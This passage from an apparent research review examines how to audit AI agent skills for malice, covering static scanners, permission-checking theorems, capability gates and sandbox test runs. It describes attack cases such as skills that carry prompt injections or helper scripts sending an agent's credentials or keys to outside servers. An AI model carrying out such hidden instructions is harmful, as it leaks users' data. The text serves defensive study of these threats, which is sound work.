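Rice's theorem implies that a scanner that always gives a verdict will be wrong about some possible skill, but it does not set a minimum error rate on real ones. The scanners in Yang and colleagues' study missed attacks for more ordinary reasons, such as lacking the relevant rules or rating findings too low.

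### Narrower questions with answers

You can clearly tell something about whether a skill is malicious by reading it. GPT-5.5 did far better than chance in Huang and colleagues' test. Part of that could reflect accidental differences between the malicious and benign collections, but the model wasn't trained on their labels, so most of it probably came from the skills' content.

An auditor can also answer a narrower question with more certainty, such as whether a skill can use the network. Metere separates a skill's scripts from its prose for this purpose. A program can analyse a script and list every kind of effect it might have. If the program reaches code it can't follow, such as code that builds and runs more code, it treats that code as capable of any effect. This kind of analysis doesn't work on the prose, because the prose's effect depends on how a language model responds to it.

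Metere therefore puts a gate between the agent and the computer instead of analysing the prose. The gate rejects any tool call that needs a capability the skill hasn't declared. If a skill declares only file reading, the agent can't use a tool to upload anything, whatever the instructions are and however the model interprets them.

This protection has gaps. The malicious CSV summariser described at the start could declare file reading and network access, and the gate would then allow the upload. An agent can also reveal private data in an ordinary message, which needs no capability, and a person can approve an action they should refuse. Metere's formal definition requires that the agent never request an undeclared capability. That is too strict, because a gate can block a request but can't prevent the model from making it. The released software also uses text patterns to detect what scripts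 do, so its guarantee for scripts holds only if those patterns catch every relevant operation.

The wording of a rule also affects how easy it is to check. Pérez-Acle recommends requirements that a program can meet by visibly doing something, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. A short record can show that the program did this, but no record can rule out that it will someday leak a secret.

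### What SkillFortify's theorems cover

SkillFortify is unusual among skill scanners because it comes with formal guarantees. It tracks eight kinds of resource, including files, the network and the command line. For each resource, a skill can need one of four levels of access: none, read, write or admin. SkillFortify infers the level from the skill's contents. A web address, for example, implies read access to the network, and a command that sends data to a website implies write access. The scanner then checks this condition:

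inferred access ≤ declared access, for every resource

If the condition holds, Bhardwaj's main theorem guarantees that the skill will never exceed its declared access when it runs. The proof assumes that the inferred access covers everything the skill could do. Bhardwaj checks this assumption one rule at a time, but only for actions that match a rule's pattern. If an action matches no pattern, SkillFortify infers no access for it, and the assumption fails.

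The guarantee therefore covers natural-language instructions only where they contain text that matches the patterns, such as a web address or a word for a file operation. The theorem does not cover the many other ways of phrasing the same request that a language model can interpret.

Even with perfect patterns, the theorem would not separate honest skills from malicious ones. The parcel tracker described earlier needs to read an environment variable and send data over the network. A malicious copy that sent the key to a thief would need the same access, because SkillFortify's levels do not include the destination. Both versions would pass if they declared that access.

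The check also needs a declaration to compare with. OpenClaw lets authors publish skills without declaring any capabilities, and MCP servers declare the inputs of their tools but not the access they need. SkillFortify can still scan such extensions for dangerous patterns, but its guarantee doesn't apply to them.

Bhardwaj acknowledges most of this, and writes that the theorem is about staying within declared capabilities, not about detecting malware. The test results support the distinction. Pattern matching alone caught all 250 of the attacks that SkillFortify detected in its own benchmark, including 21 of 24 prompt injections. A separate check, which looks for encoded data together with an outside address, caught no others. Bhardwaj has also designed a sandbox that would enforce declared permissions while a skill runs, but has not yet built it.

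The theorems also don't solve the problem of combinations. A file reader and a network tool are dangerous together because of their combined permissions. Bhardwaj argues that if two skills each stay within their own permissions, they will stay within their combined permissions when installed together, but that doesn't rule out this danger.

### Evidence from running skills

Running a skill can show whether an agent follows an instruction, which files it opens and where it tries to send them. Truong-Le and colleagues measured how much this helps in the test mentioned earlier. Claude Opus 4.8 ran each skill in a sandbox for up to 300 seconds, and other models then gave a verdict. The table shows how their errors changed with the evidence they received.

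| Evidence given to the models | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Benign skills flagged (of 60) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill's contents only | 54 | 21 | 0.70 |
| Contents and static findings | 28 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Contents and sandbox record | 63 | 5 | 0.85 |
| Contents, static findings and sandbox record | 68 | 5 | 0.89 |

The sandbox record helped most, adding nine correct detections and removing 16 false alarms. Static findings without a sandbox record cut detections almost in half, possibly because the models treated a lack of serious findings as a sign of safety. Together with the sandbox record, the same findings led to five more detections and no additional false alarms.

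Some of the improvement may have come from giving the other models a capable model's opinion of the skill, rather than from showing them what happened when it ran. The sandbox record included the steps that Claude Opus 4.8 had refused to take and its reasons. A fairer test of the sandbox would give the other models Claude's opinion in both conditions but the record of its actions in only one.

Lan and Xiao's system, Runtime Skill Audit, tailors each test run to the skill being audited. It first identifies which files, tools and services the skill might misuse. It then generates an ordinary task that would involve them, fills a sandbox with suitable files and fake credentials, and judges the record of what the agent does. If a run fails for technical reasons, the system tries to repair the setup so that the failure is not counted as good behaviour.

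In a test on 50 malicious and 50 benign skills, the system caught 44 of the malicious ones and flagged 4 of the benign ones. Its accuracy was 90%, compared with 77% for the best static scanner tested. With only 50 benign skills, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 19%. Without its stored knowledge of attacks and lessons from earlier runs, the system caught 41 malicious skills and flagged 8 benign ones, so running the skills was not enough by itself to get the best results.

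Lan and Xiao's main example also shows that running a skill still involves reading it. A skill called report-brief-sync appeared to summarise reports. During the test, the agent opened the skill's helper script and found code that would send the agent's login details to an outside server. It refused to run the script, so no data left the sandbox. The system correctly labelled the skill harmful based on the code the agent had read.

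A clean run is much weaker evidence than a harmful one, because the harm may need a different request, file or date to trigger it. Suppose a skill misbehaves on 1 in 100 ordinary tasks. Three randomly chosen tasks would have about a 3% chance of revealing the problem, and a 95% chance would take about 300 tasks. Well-chosen tasks should do better, but testers can't design a task for a trigger they haven't thought of. Lan and Xiao therefore call their method behavioural testing, not a complete proof of safety.

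### Proof, estimate or comparison

People who disagree about whether a skill can be audited may have different kinds of audit in mind. One kind is a proof that a skill can never cause harm. No study provides such a proof for natural-language instructions, and none could do so for every safe skill. Existing proofs concern permissions. They are useful if the agent's software enforces those permissions, because the user then doesn't have to rely on the skill's wording to keep the agent within them. But they don't show that a skill will use its permissions for the user's benefit.

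An audit can also estimate risk, though the evidence supports ranking skills by risk more than assigning each one a probability. Good scanners usually give malicious skills higher scores than benign ones, and sandbox records improve their verdicts. But SkillScreen's calibrated probabilities became unreliable on skills from unfamiliar sources, and Truong-Le and colleagues warn that their sandbox score is not a calibrated probability. A marketplace can reasonably use such scores to decide which skills a person should review first, but it has no good basis for telling a user that a skill has a 5% chance of being malicious unless it has checked its scores on a recent sample of its own skills.

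The evidence best supports an audit that compares a skill's contents and behaviour with its declared purpose. An auditor can point to a specific difference, such as an upload that the description does not mention, and the author or user can check it. This comparison could expose most of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, but it could miss the roughly one in four that had no undocumented capabilities. Honest authors can also write inaccurate descriptions, so a mismatch is a reason to ask questions before blocking a skill.

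Auditors also have to state the conditions of such an audit so that users can judge how closely those conditions match their own, which they can't do from a label of "safe" alone. For example, an auditor might report that version 1.2 of a skill made no unexplained network connections during ten file-organising tasks, with a named model and a given set of other skills installed.
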